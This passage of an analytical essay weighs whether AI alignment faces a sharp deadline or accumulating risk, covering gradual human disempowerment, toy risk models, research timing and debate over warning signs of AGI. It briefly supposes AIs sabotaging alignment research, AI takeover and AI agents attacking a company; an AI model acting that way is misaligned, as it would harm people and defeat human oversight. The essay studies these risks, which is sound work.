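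This deadline is even harder to date than the arrival of a system able to take over. Two societies could use the same AI and weaken at the same rate, yet collapse ten years apart because a large shock happened to hit one earlier. Partial progress is also worth more before such a deadline than before a first critical try. If engineers secure half the vulnerable devices in the scenario, they make the attack smaller, whereas an alignment method that half works on the first system able to take over might achieve nothing.

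In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the loss doesn't need a trigger. They call the eventual loss effectively irreversible and list the location of the tipping points as an open research question. If people can reverse the change at the start but not thirty years later, they must lose that ability in between, but they could lose it gradually over decades. In the invented country, an ordinary law might be enough to reverse course in the fifth year. By the fifteenth, the same law might cause an economic crisis, and by the twenty-fifth, the government might be unable to enforce it.

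Christiano described something similar in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees", which together would be much more powerful than humans. Over time, he said, people would become unable to reverse this, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, wouldn't want them to. This would not require a coup on a particular day, and it resembles Kokotajlo's later view that influence over the future will probably be lost gradually.

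So the accumulative view removes the sharp deadline only in some versions. Kasirzadeh's version still has one, at an unpredictable date, and Christiano's does too if it ends abruptly. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, the deadline may be a long stretch with no obvious end, and finishing alignment research on time wouldn't be enough to make people safe.

### Would aligned AI let people resist?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disputes this last point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that the convincing versions of the story either involve misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans holding most of the power. He thinks all humans could lose power even if alignment were solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power. He describes his notes as very rough.

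Davidson argues that income from capital would replace wages, and that humans own the capital. Aligned AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income the AIs earned. Humans would still have most of the money, so they would decide which films, news and companions sold well and keep much of their influence over culture. As for the state, he doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would compete until all of them lost control. They would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to make a deal.

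Kulveit replied in the discussion under the post that investments are only as safe as the state that enforces property rights, so Davidson's remedy makes people depend more on the state. Another participant replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Kulveit also thought Davidson had the relationship between money and culture partly backwards, because culture shapes what people want to buy.

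Kulveit asked whom the government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the state as an institution, leaders might end up approving decisions they didn't really control. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship. He also doubted that formal power would keep translating into real power, citing Britain, where the state still does many things in the king's name. A commenter pointed out that this example is awkward for an argument about gradual change. Kings lost their power through civil war, revolution and the threat of both, so the closer parallel might be a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender in the rest.

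Participants agreed more about advisers. One respondent granted that truthful, aligned AI advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers now. One of the paper's authors added that even a well-informed leader might accept a selfish bargain, such as a century of wealth and power followed by an AI takeover. Davidson objected that this sounded like misalignment, since the leader could instead hand over to an AI that represented human interests. The author denied this, but said the "true objection" was that safe AI may perform much worse than unsafe AI. Competition could then stop companies from using an alignment solution that researchers had already found.

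Part of this disagreement is about the word "alignment". Kulveit means AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts in a way that isn't egregiously bad. An AI that produces clickbait for a profitable company or helps a government ignore its voters could meet that standard. Davidson's objection is quite strong against the claim that every human loses power, but much weaker against the claim that people who own no capital and run no government do. He agrees that these people could lose most of their influence without anyone setting out to take it.

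Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, with hundreds of firms adapting those companies' models for customers. In his scenario, people prefer AI that flatters them, companies find that truthful AI makes them look bad, and eventually hardly anybody hears a clear warning. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted that market pressure would be strong enough to suppress the truth so completely.

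### Can people wait and respond?

Davidson's most important suggestion about deadlines is that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. A takeover or an AI-assisted coup might leave no time to respond, but people could watch gradual disempowerment begin, understand it better than they do today and use powerful AI to help. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AIs could work on the problem for years while people were losing power. If those AIs were fairly well aligned, they could probably solve it, and if they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI seeking power.

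This is a good reason to expect some correction. But people have to notice the problem while they can still act on it, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account, their abilities to notice and to act decline together. Growth may hide the loss of influence, and the institutions that would have to respond may already answer to somebody else. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about whether people would learn faster than they lost influence. Even on Davidson's view, it would be sensible to start measuring human influence early, since his plan relies on somebody seeing the decline begin.

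Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic about adaptation. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned them around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need similar time to learn how to use AI. They want governments to prepare for many kinds of harm by building resilience, so that society can absorb shocks and recover from them. They worry that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and make society more fragile. If they are right, a sharp deadline is unlikely, because people would keep correcting mistakes as the technology spread. But their position relies on society's capacity for recovery, which Kasirzadeh fears AI will wear down. Slow adoption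 would give institutions more time to preserve that capacity, but competition could push firms and governments to hand decisions to AI before they have learned to do it safely.

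## Models of risk over time

Davidson and Kulveit disagreed about whether people would learn to manage AI faster than they lost influence over it. Mathematical models can't settle this disagreement, because their results depend on numbers nobody has measured. But they can show which assumptions make a deadline sharp and how much an extra year of alignment research would be worth under each.

If risk accumulates, with hazard rates h1, h2 and so on up to hn in successive years, the chance of surviving all n years is

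S = (1 − h1) × (1 − h2) × … × (1 − hn)

If the hazard rate is 5% in the first year, 3% in the second and 1% in the third, the chance of surviving all three years is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 91%.

A cliff needs a different formula, since everything depends on whether alignment is ready when the cliff comes. Let p1 be the probability that it comes in year 1, and R1 the chance that researchers have solved alignment by then, and so on for later years. Then

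P(ready) = p1R1 + p2R2 + … + pnRn

Readiness at each date counts in proportion to how likely that date is.

### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chance that researchers have solved alignment starts at zero and rises by 8 percentage points a year. If the deadline comes in exactly five years, they have a 40% chance of being ready and a 60% chance of being late. They would need a little over six years to reach a 50% chance, so someone who compared only the median dates would conclude that alignment will be late and overlook the 40% chance that it will be ready.

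If the cliff is equally likely to come in two, five or eight years, the chances of being ready are 16%, 40% and 64%, which again average 40%. Uncertainty about the date makes no difference here because progress is steady, so a cliff three years early lowers the chance of being ready by 24 points and one three years late raises it by the same amount.

Accumulating risk can be modeled as a yearly hazard of 5% multiplied by the share of the alignment problem that is still unsolved. In the first year the whole problem is unsolved, so the hazard is 5%. In the second year 92% is unsolved and the hazard is 4.6%, and by the tenth year it is down to 1.4%. Compounded over the decade, these hazards give a loss of about 28%, compared with 40% if nobody did any research.

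A one-year head start raises the chance of being ready for the cliff by 8 percentage points, whether or not the date is certain. In the accumulating case, it cuts the ten-year loss from about 28% to about 25%. The 5% hazard is arbitrary, and with a hazard of 10% the same head start would cut the loss by between 4 and 5 points, so this comparison doesn't show that research matters more before a cliff.

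### Why the two cases look alike

A planner who doesn't know the date of a cliff may have trouble telling it from a smooth hazard. Suppose a cliff has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance of disaster in a given year is then 5% multiplied by the chance that alignment is unsolved, as in the accumulating case. Over ten years the loss is about 27% with the cliff and 28% with accumulating risk, because a society that gets past the cliff safely faces no further danger, while accumulating risk continues.

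A curve of estimated risk may be smooth only because the planner doesn't know when the deadline falls, so its smoothness is poor evidence that the danger itself changes gradually.

Before a cliff, "40% ready" means a 40% chance that researchers have solved the whole problem, whereas in the accumulating case it means they have solved 40% of it. If they were certain to solve exactly 40%, the accumulating hazard would still fall by 40%, but a cliff that required a complete solution would be fatal.

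The models also differ in how much time people have to correct mistakes. Suppose that after three years researchers discover a flaw in their methods and have to start over. If risk accumulates, the ten-year loss rises from 28% to about 34%. With a cliff in year five, the chance of being ready drops from 40% to 16%, and if nobody finds the flaw before the cliff, the chance is zero.

The cliff calculation assumes that alignment is solved in one step, that failing to solve it in time always leads to catastrophe, and that research goes at the same speed whether the cliff comes early or late. If researchers learn mostly by studying the strongest AI models, fast AI progress would bring the cliff forward but speed up alignment research too. In the extreme case, researchers might be 40% ready whether the cliff came in year two or year eight.

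### When research speeds up or slows down

These results depend on the convenient assumption that progress is steady. In the table, all three research programmes have a 64% chance of success after eight years. For the programme that speeds up, the chance grows with the square of time, reaching 1% after one year, 4% after two and 9% after three. For the one that slows down, it grows with the square root of time, so it reaches 32%, half its eight-year value, after only two years.

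| Research progress | Ready for a cliff in year 5 | Ready if the cliff is equally likely in year 2, 5 or 8 | Readiness one year further on (cliff in year 5) | Ten-year loss if risk accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40% | 40% | 8 points more | 28% |
| Speeding up | 25% | 31% | 11 points more | 31% |
| Slowing down | 51% | 49% | 5 points more | 25% |

If research speeds up, uncertainty about the deadline improves the odds of being ready in time, because a late deadline adds more readiness than an early one takes away. If research slows down, uncertainty makes the odds slightly worse.

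Delaying the deadline by a year helps most when research is speeding up, but starting research a year earlier may help much less. If research speeds up because better AI models become available, starting early doesn't make them arrive sooner. It only adds a slow year at the beginning, worth perhaps a single point.

It isn't obvious which pattern is right. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two countries racing to build advanced AI, assumes diminishing returns to research time. In the model, the chance of aligned AI is almost zero with no research time and approaches certainty as the time grows, with each extra year adding less than the one before. That seems reasonable if researchers solve the easy problems first, but less so if AI takes over much of the research or if the important experiments are impossible until AI systems are stronger.

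### How long to wait

The worked example takes the date of the cliff as given. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese considers which date would be best, since waiting for superintelligence leaves the world exposed to other dangers.

He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take about fifty years to solve. He thinks progress could be roughly linear because a growing number of researchers and more relevant AI models to study could offset diminishing returns.

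Delay also prolongs other dangers that an aligned superintelligence might remove. McAleese takes estimates of these from Ord's book *The Precipice*. State risks such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids add up to only about 0.003% a year. If these were the only other risks, a year's delay would reduce AI risk about 300 times as much as it increased them, and even a thousand-year delay would add little state risk.

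The comparison is closer for other new technologies. Ord's risk estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers total about 8% over a century, similar to his 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could help people through these other transitions. But hurrying to build it first would leave less time for alignment, so McAleese prefers to slow down dangerous technologies in general while speeding up protective ones. He concludes that an extra year of delay would probably still help, but a delay of centuries probably wouldn't.

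McAleese argues that his estimates need only be right to within a factor of ten. That is enough for state risks, where the gap is a factor of 300. But 8% a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly, so an alignment gain of one percentage point is only about twelve times larger. If the true gain were a tenth of his guess, the two would nearly cancel. He also discusses some effects of delay that he doesn't model. For example, cheaper computer hardware could let many more groups build a superintelligence, including groups with no safety team.

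### Why faster growth can lower total risk

Economists have studied the broader question of whether it is safer to develop technology slowly when new technology can destroy civilisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that it often isn't.

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage with a hazard of 1% a year, after which it is safe. If the stage lasts 40 years, the chance of survival is about 67%. If technology advances twice as fast and the stage lasts only 20 years, the chance is about 82%. Faster growth could look reckless to people living at the time because it may bring the danger sooner, but it also shortens the dangerous stage.

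Trammell and Aschenbrenner express this with X, the total area under the hazard curve. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). If technology moves through every level faster, each level adds less to X. If the hazard never falls far enough for X to be finite, a catastrophe is eventually certain, with or without a temporary acceleration. Stopping at a fixed level of technology is the worst choice in this model, because even a small constant hazard eventually causes a catastrophe.

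This doesn't explain why the future should be safer than the present. The economists argue that rich societies spend more on safety. In their model, a planner can give up some consumption to lower the hazard. A poor society has urgent uses for its money, so it accepts dangerous technologies as they arrive. As people get richer, another holiday or a bigger house matters less to them, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology improves, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

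One simulation starts with a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, which begins to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of long-term survival is then about 65%. With these numbers, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The result also depends on the value of extra consumption falling quickly enough as people get richer. If it doesn't, the model's planner never spends enough on safety, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run.

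The conclusion is weaker for step risk, which includes the danger of a first critical try. If each new discovery carries the same risk however fast discoveries come, growth has no direct effect on total risk. If doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly hazard, faster growth increases total risk, unless better safety policy offsets it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of growth on such risks ambiguous and don't claim to have studied them thoroughly.

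The result also requires all technologies to speed up together, or a planner who responds sensibly. The paper gives a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technology speeds up. With suitable numbers, the chance of survival falls from about 14% to zero. This case seems closer to the worry about alignment, that AI will improve faster than the methods for controlling it. So although the paper is a good argument against slowing technology in general, it gives little support for speeding up AI while alignment lags behind.

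In *The Economics of p(doom)*, faster growth does raise the hazard if AI does nothing to reduce existential risk. One version of the model caps the hazard, which then settles near the cap as the economy grows. By Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, a catastrophe is still certain eventually. The disagreement is mostly about whether greater wealth leads to enough protection, and neither model tests this.

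### Both kinds of risk at once

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a more recent model that includes both state and step risk and is specifically about AI. It covers one company's progress from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This takes 18 months at full speed. The company divides its computing power among serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research.

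Slowing down adds state risk because the company operates each dangerous model for longer. It leaves step risk unchanged unless the company uses the time for safety research. The knowledge from that research lowers both risks. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 75%, a figure from a worked example by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

He then asks whether a regulator can keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling while ensuring that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late, since a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard without any safety research would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. At the speed Gan assumes, this would take about 17 months even if the company put all its computing power into safety.

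The company has 30 months in total. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed, and in practice the threshold is higher because developing the AI also takes computing power. If safety research is too slow, the regulator has to break one of the promises.

Gan finds that a fairly simple plan comes close to this limit. The company first puts everything into safety, then follows its original development schedule some months late. Because computing power quadruples every year in his scenario, a company that starts a year late can follow the delayed schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In one version of the plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

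Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so the 8% shouldn't be taken as a forecast. He also assumes that lessons from weak models largely carry over to strong ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. If those lessons lose their value, the guarantee requires more productive research. Safety knowledge accumulates gradually in this model, so partial progress lowers the hazard. The deadline comes from a competitor, which doesn't react to the company's actions.

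### When to do the work

Even if people know how much time they have, they have to decide what to do early and what to leave for later. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) favours taking computing power from customers for safety research early in the period. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less because the AI isn't yet very useful to them. In his scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The case for an early start would be weaker if safety research became much more productive later.

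Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that it is hard to tell far in advance what work a danger will require. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI research would have solved it anyway. If she waited, she would know more about what was needed. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

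But some kinds of work are better done early. Changing direction helps more before people have gone far the wrong way. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come first. An hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last reason. Overall, he advised building up people, money and knowledge of priorities first, and doing most of the specialist research closer to the danger.

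Cotton-Barratt (2015) wrote *Allocating risk mitigation across time* when surveys suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. The paper argues that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do more direct research early. If AI comes late, many other people will have time to work on safety, but if it comes soon, only those working now can help, and their work will be a larger share of the total.

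Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the work done on it. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so an extra researcher-year is worth ten times more on a problem that will get a tenth as much work. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The value of extra work on the early case, relative to the late one, is

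(relative likelihood) × (relative usefulness of work done now) × (total work in the late case ÷ total work in the early case)

The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI, even though the researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

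He also built a model with the opposite bias, in which work done today attracts more work in the future and the field grows exponentially. In that model, the late case came out about one and a half times as valuable as the early one. He thought the truth probably lay between the two models, and he only weakly favoured more work on early AI.

The estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest figures for each factor in the first model gives about 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt admitted that two people's estimates could lead to opposite conclusions. He also treated each safety problem as either solved or unsolved, so neither model includes the value of reducing a danger without removing it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* extends the approach by calculating a full yearly budget for research and for gaining influence, but it assumes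 that a single funder controls all the money.

Ord has since applied similar reasoning to his own work. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in 2026, he says a book takes about five years to have a real impact and puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five. A new book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He adds that safety work may also be more valuable now because fewer people are doing it, which can outweigh the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

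The 80% figure treats the arrival of transformative AI as a cliff. If risk accumulates instead, the discount for long projects would be smaller.

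## The argument that no clear warning will come, and the experiments behind it

Ord's advice to leave most specialist research until the danger is closer assumes that somebody can tell when it is closer. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people would get no signal they could all agree on to show that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. AGI is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He was trying to persuade people who thought it was too distant for alignment research to be worth starting.

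The essay begins with fire alarms in buildings. Yudkowsky couldn't remember one that had signaled a real fire. Smoke coming under a door is better evidence, yet he thinks people hesitate when they see smoke and leave readily when an alarm rings. His explanation is that the alarm creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. People can then walk out without fear of looking silly.

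### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's evidence comes from an experiment in Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students filled out a questionnaire in a room while smoke came in through a vent. Some were alone, some were in groups of three real participants, and some sat with two actors told to show no concern.

Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those in a room with two passive actors. Somebody reported it in three of the eight groups of three real participants, and the other five groups stayed in the room even when the smoke made them cough. If each person in a group had been as likely to report it as a person alone, and had decided independently, about 98% of the groups would have reported it (1 − 0.25³). With independent decisions, a rate of three groups in eight corresponds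 to about a 15% chance of each person reporting it.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to seem calm while checking how the others react. Since everyone does this, everyone sees a room full of calm people. Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different account, in which people who see others relaxed don't interpret the smoke as dangerous. Many of the students who hadn't reported the smoke told them they had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people.

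If people privately believe AI is dangerous but are embarrassed to say so, an event that removes the embarrassment could lead many of them to act quickly. If other people's calm has convinced them that there is no danger, they also need better evidence.

Another experiment suggests that embarrassment may not be the full explanation. Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms, supposedly for a group discussion, and let them hear another participant having what sounded like a seizure. The students couldn't talk to one another or find out what anyone else was doing. Those who believed that only they could hear the seizure were much more likely to help, and responded much faster, than those who believed four others could hear it too. Nobody was watching the students, so they had less reason to worry about looking foolish. Those who thought others could hear may have expected someone else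 to help.

### Five reasons not to wait

Most of Yudkowsky's case doesn't depend on psychology. He gives five reasons against waiting for a sign that AGI is near.

Yudkowsky takes the first from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it straight away. Anyone who wanted to wait should be able to say what needs doing and how long before the landing each job should start. Yudkowsky thinks that people who put off alignment research usually have no such schedule.

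His second reason is that even people on the verge of a breakthrough have failed to see it coming, and others had even less chance. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Some respected thinkers were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights had done it.

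Yudkowsky chose these examples because the experts were wrong, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. He doesn't claim that "fifty years" usually means two. He points out that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, and that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether it is years or decades away. He also says that three months before Fermi produced a chain reaction, Fermi no longer thought it was far off, because by then he could see how to do it. The people on the leading project may therefore get some warning even when the public gets none.

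The third reason, which follows from this, is that a breakthrough arrives when the best-informed people know enough to make it, but everyone else judges how far away it is by their own, more limited knowledge. An AI researcher outside the leading project could sincerely say that nobody has solved a problem that someone solved last month.

Fourth, researchers judge the difficulty of future work by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky asked online how many years back one would have to go for a single graduate student in 2017 to match in a week what the whole neural network field could do at that earlier time. The most common answer was about five years. Engineers at the frontier will always find their work hard because they are paid to work on the hard parts, so they can't judge from that difficulty how close AGI is.

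Finally, Yudkowsky doubts that most confident forecasts come from any model of progress. At a conference where prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then between 50% and 60%, and within months a new method had reached about 70%. The prediction hadn't failed, but Yudkowsky thought the person who made it might be nervous.

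Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines would do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Others were asked the same about every task, and their answer was 44 years. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people were producing numbers they had no way to estimate. A commenter on the essay suggested instead that the people asked about occupations, who had first given dates for several easier jobs, may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent. Even then, a 77-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions is a good reason not to rely on either.

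### Why the signs stay arguable

Yudkowsky allows that there may be many signs of AGI before it arrives. But he claims people will always be able to argue about what they mean, because people learn about both the machine and the task from an impressive result. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mostly that a computer could win at chess without much general intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, impressed Yudkowsky more because its methods seemed more general. But he admitted that neither he nor anyone else knew whether a victory at Go meant AGI within ten years, because finding out would require watching what happened on a thousand Earths.

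He therefore expected people to stay about equally uncertain until very near the end. One commenter compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is twenty more rolls. In the same way, a deadline with a constant yearly chance of arriving never looks any closer. The comparison may not hold for AI, because past rolls don't affect the next one, while each year of AI research adds to what people can do and measure.

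Some of the essay's details are out of date. Yudkowsky imagined that in the last couple of years before AGI, sceptics would still be objecting that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. Chatbots can now do this, but people still disagree about how near AGI is, as he predicted. He had said he made up the scenario to be concrete, so it isn't a failed forecast.

Yudkowsky also expected that saying AGI was ten years off would become acceptable only very near the end. In 2026, Hinton told members of Congress that they had perhaps a year to act. Either such warnings became acceptable earlier than Yudkowsky expected or the end really is close, and his argument gives no way to tell which.

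Commenters wondered whether an accident might serve as a warning where an achievement wouldn't, and one imagined an "AI Chernobyl". Yudkowsky doubted that any event would suddenly wake people up. If a country is careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit password, he wrote, it won't become competent after thieves reveal a hundred million of them. He called this the law of continued failure, though it is more of a rule of thumb. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, is one way to test it.

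### Do fire alarms work this way?

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts who led the survey Yudkowsky cited, agreed with about half of his essay. Like him, she expected no single event to make everyone accept the danger of AGI. But she didn't think people needed one, because even fire alarms rarely work as he describes.

Grace points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rings. The person who is alone gets up to investigate, while the people sitting with actors stay seated. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for instructions, then leave quickly when someone in a warden's vest tells them to go. She also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. According to an evacuation expert she quotes, customers who had paid for their meals could see the smoke and hear the alarm but thought they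 had time to finish eating. Grace cautions that the alarm may have come too late to help.

When alarms do work, she thinks it is for several reasons. They wake people who are asleep and alert people in other parts of the building. In schools and dormitories, an alarm also means that an authority wants everyone out, so leaving is no longer a sign of fear. Perhaps most usefully for AI, an alarm gives a worried person something to point to besides their own judgement. A survey result or a striking new program can serve some of these purposes for a danger from AI, even if it persuades only five people.

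Grace thinks groups normally respond to a possible danger by talking about it cautiously. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person agrees, a third goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried depending on what that person finds. Fear of embarrassment slows this down, often by leading people to turn early warnings into jokes. The first person to take the danger seriously faces the most disapproval, and each person who joins makes it easier for the next. Eventually the worried people may form their own group, whose members gain more approval from one another than they lose from everyone else.

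She isn't sure that the smoke experiment shows a bias. Three people who each doubt that the smoke is dangerous have more information than one, and perhaps people who are alone overreact. The participants were also right that they were in no danger. She would find it equally awkward to leave the room if hundred-dollar bills seemed to be falling outside the window, a situation that doesn't involve fear. She calls people who are inhibited by an audience in this way "groupstruck". Still, she guesses that social pressure works against caution somewhat more often than for it, and advises people to adjust for that.

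### Dangers without an alarm

If Grace is right, history should contain dangers that people acted on without any alarm. She offers several, though she says she doesn't know all of them well:

- Ozone: a few worried scientists investigated first. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them.
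- Recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms: a small number of scientists raised concerns about some experiments, and others opposed them right up to the Asilomar conference on how to do the work safely.
- Climate change: different people would name different moments as the alarm, and concern became common without everyone agreeing.
- Covid: concern rose and fell in waves, and people differed greatly in how careful they were.
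- Nuclear weapons: the bombing of Hiroshima comes closest to a moment when the whole world noticed together, yet Japan hadn't surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

She also cites AI itself as a risk that machine-learning researchers had come to take fairly seriously without a fire alarm. In a survey she helped run, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

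A commenter on her essay accepted that most dangers have no natural alarm but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that creating common knowledge takes effort and that people will be badly unprepared if nobody has built a way to do it. The commenter saw little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster, and cited Covid, the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl and global warming as cases where they hadn't.

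The two lists conflict less than they seem to, since climate change and Covid appear on both. People did become concerned about them, but too slowly or unevenly to prevent great harm. Ozone and recombinant DNA support Grace's argument better. But the ozone layer could recover once people stopped using the chemicals that damaged it, so a slow response harmed people's health and delayed the recovery without making it impossible. Neither list is a fair sample, because disasters get more attention than dangers that people dealt with quietly.

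Grace's examples show that concern can grow without an alarm, but not that it will grow fast enough. She says in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than average, and suspects that people will act together too late. She disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about what to do next. She objects to the inference that, because no alarm will come, people should act now as if they were already convinced. She would rather they follow the evidence as it changes and make it easier for one another to voice concern.

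### What bystanders do in the street

Later research on bystanders gives some support to Grace's picture of individuals who act first. In *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. The kinds of help they counted included making a calming gesture, pulling an aggressor away and consoling a victim. At least one bystander helped in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average nearly four of about sixteen bystanders did.

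More bystanders also made help more likely. Each extra person multiplied the odds of help by about 1.1. If a victim had an 80% chance of help, ten more bystanders would raise it to about 91%.

These findings are compatible with the smoke experiment, because Philpot and colleagues measured whether anybody helped, not whether each person was less willing to help in company. The results for groups in the smoky room imply that each person had a 15% chance of acting. If sixteen people each had that chance and decided independently, at least one would act about 92% of the time. The similarity to Philpot and colleagues' figure is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how somebody in a crowd can be likely to help even when each person is reluctant.

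The 90.9% figure probably depends on the setting and the definition of intervention. The cameras covered city centres with many bars, and a single open-handed gesture was enough to count. However, the footage had no sound, so the researchers missed people who helped only by speaking. Earlier studies found widely varying rates. One based on official records found attempts at mediation in 10.8% of disputes, while observers in bars saw bystanders calm things down in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of fights. According to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019), a study of 500 police files found that someone intervened in about three in four assaults. That estimate may be too low, since the police never hear about some fights that bystanders stop.

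The distinction between one person's reluctance and a crowd's response probably carries over to AI. Among many thousands of AI researchers, a few will speak up early even if most stay quiet, and some already have.

But a street fight lasts a few minutes, everyone present can see what is happening, and one or two people can often stop it by stepping between the fighters. A warning about AI may concern something years away that experts dispute, and the person who gives it can't remove the danger alone. Even in the smoky room, a student only had to tell the experimenter. Yudkowsky thought early warnings would get lost among the voices of excited futurists and sober sceptics, not that nobody would speak up, and the footage can't show whether listeners would pick out the right warnings.

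The risks of intervening differ too. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020) reported in *Cross-national CCTV footage shows low victimization risk for bystander interveners* that people who step into public conflicts seldom become victims. An AI researcher who objects to a project does not risk physical injury but may lose a job or a reputation. Those losses can last for years while the researcher waits to find out whether the warning was right.

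### A claim about visibility

One commenter complained that Yudkowsky assumes AI will rapidly surpass human ability. Others replied that he argues for this elsewhere. The fire-alarm essay doesn't depend on that assumption, because it is about whether people will recognise the danger together, not whether the danger will arrive suddenly.

The lack of an alarm is no evidence that alignment has a sharp deadline, though it would make any such deadline more dangerous. The essay fits a sharp deadline at an unknown date, but it also fits the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since people could argue for decades about whether they were losing control. A sharp deadline at a known date would be perfectly visible.

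How much agreement people need depends on what they are trying to do. A parliament can pass a law while a large minority thinks the danger is imaginary, so the gradual rise in concern that Grace describes might be enough. In Kokotajlo's example of the boxed system, every group able to build a dangerous AI has to hold back, and one unconvinced group could make the effort fail. In that case, Yudkowsky's standard of a sign that everyone accepts is closer to what safety would require.

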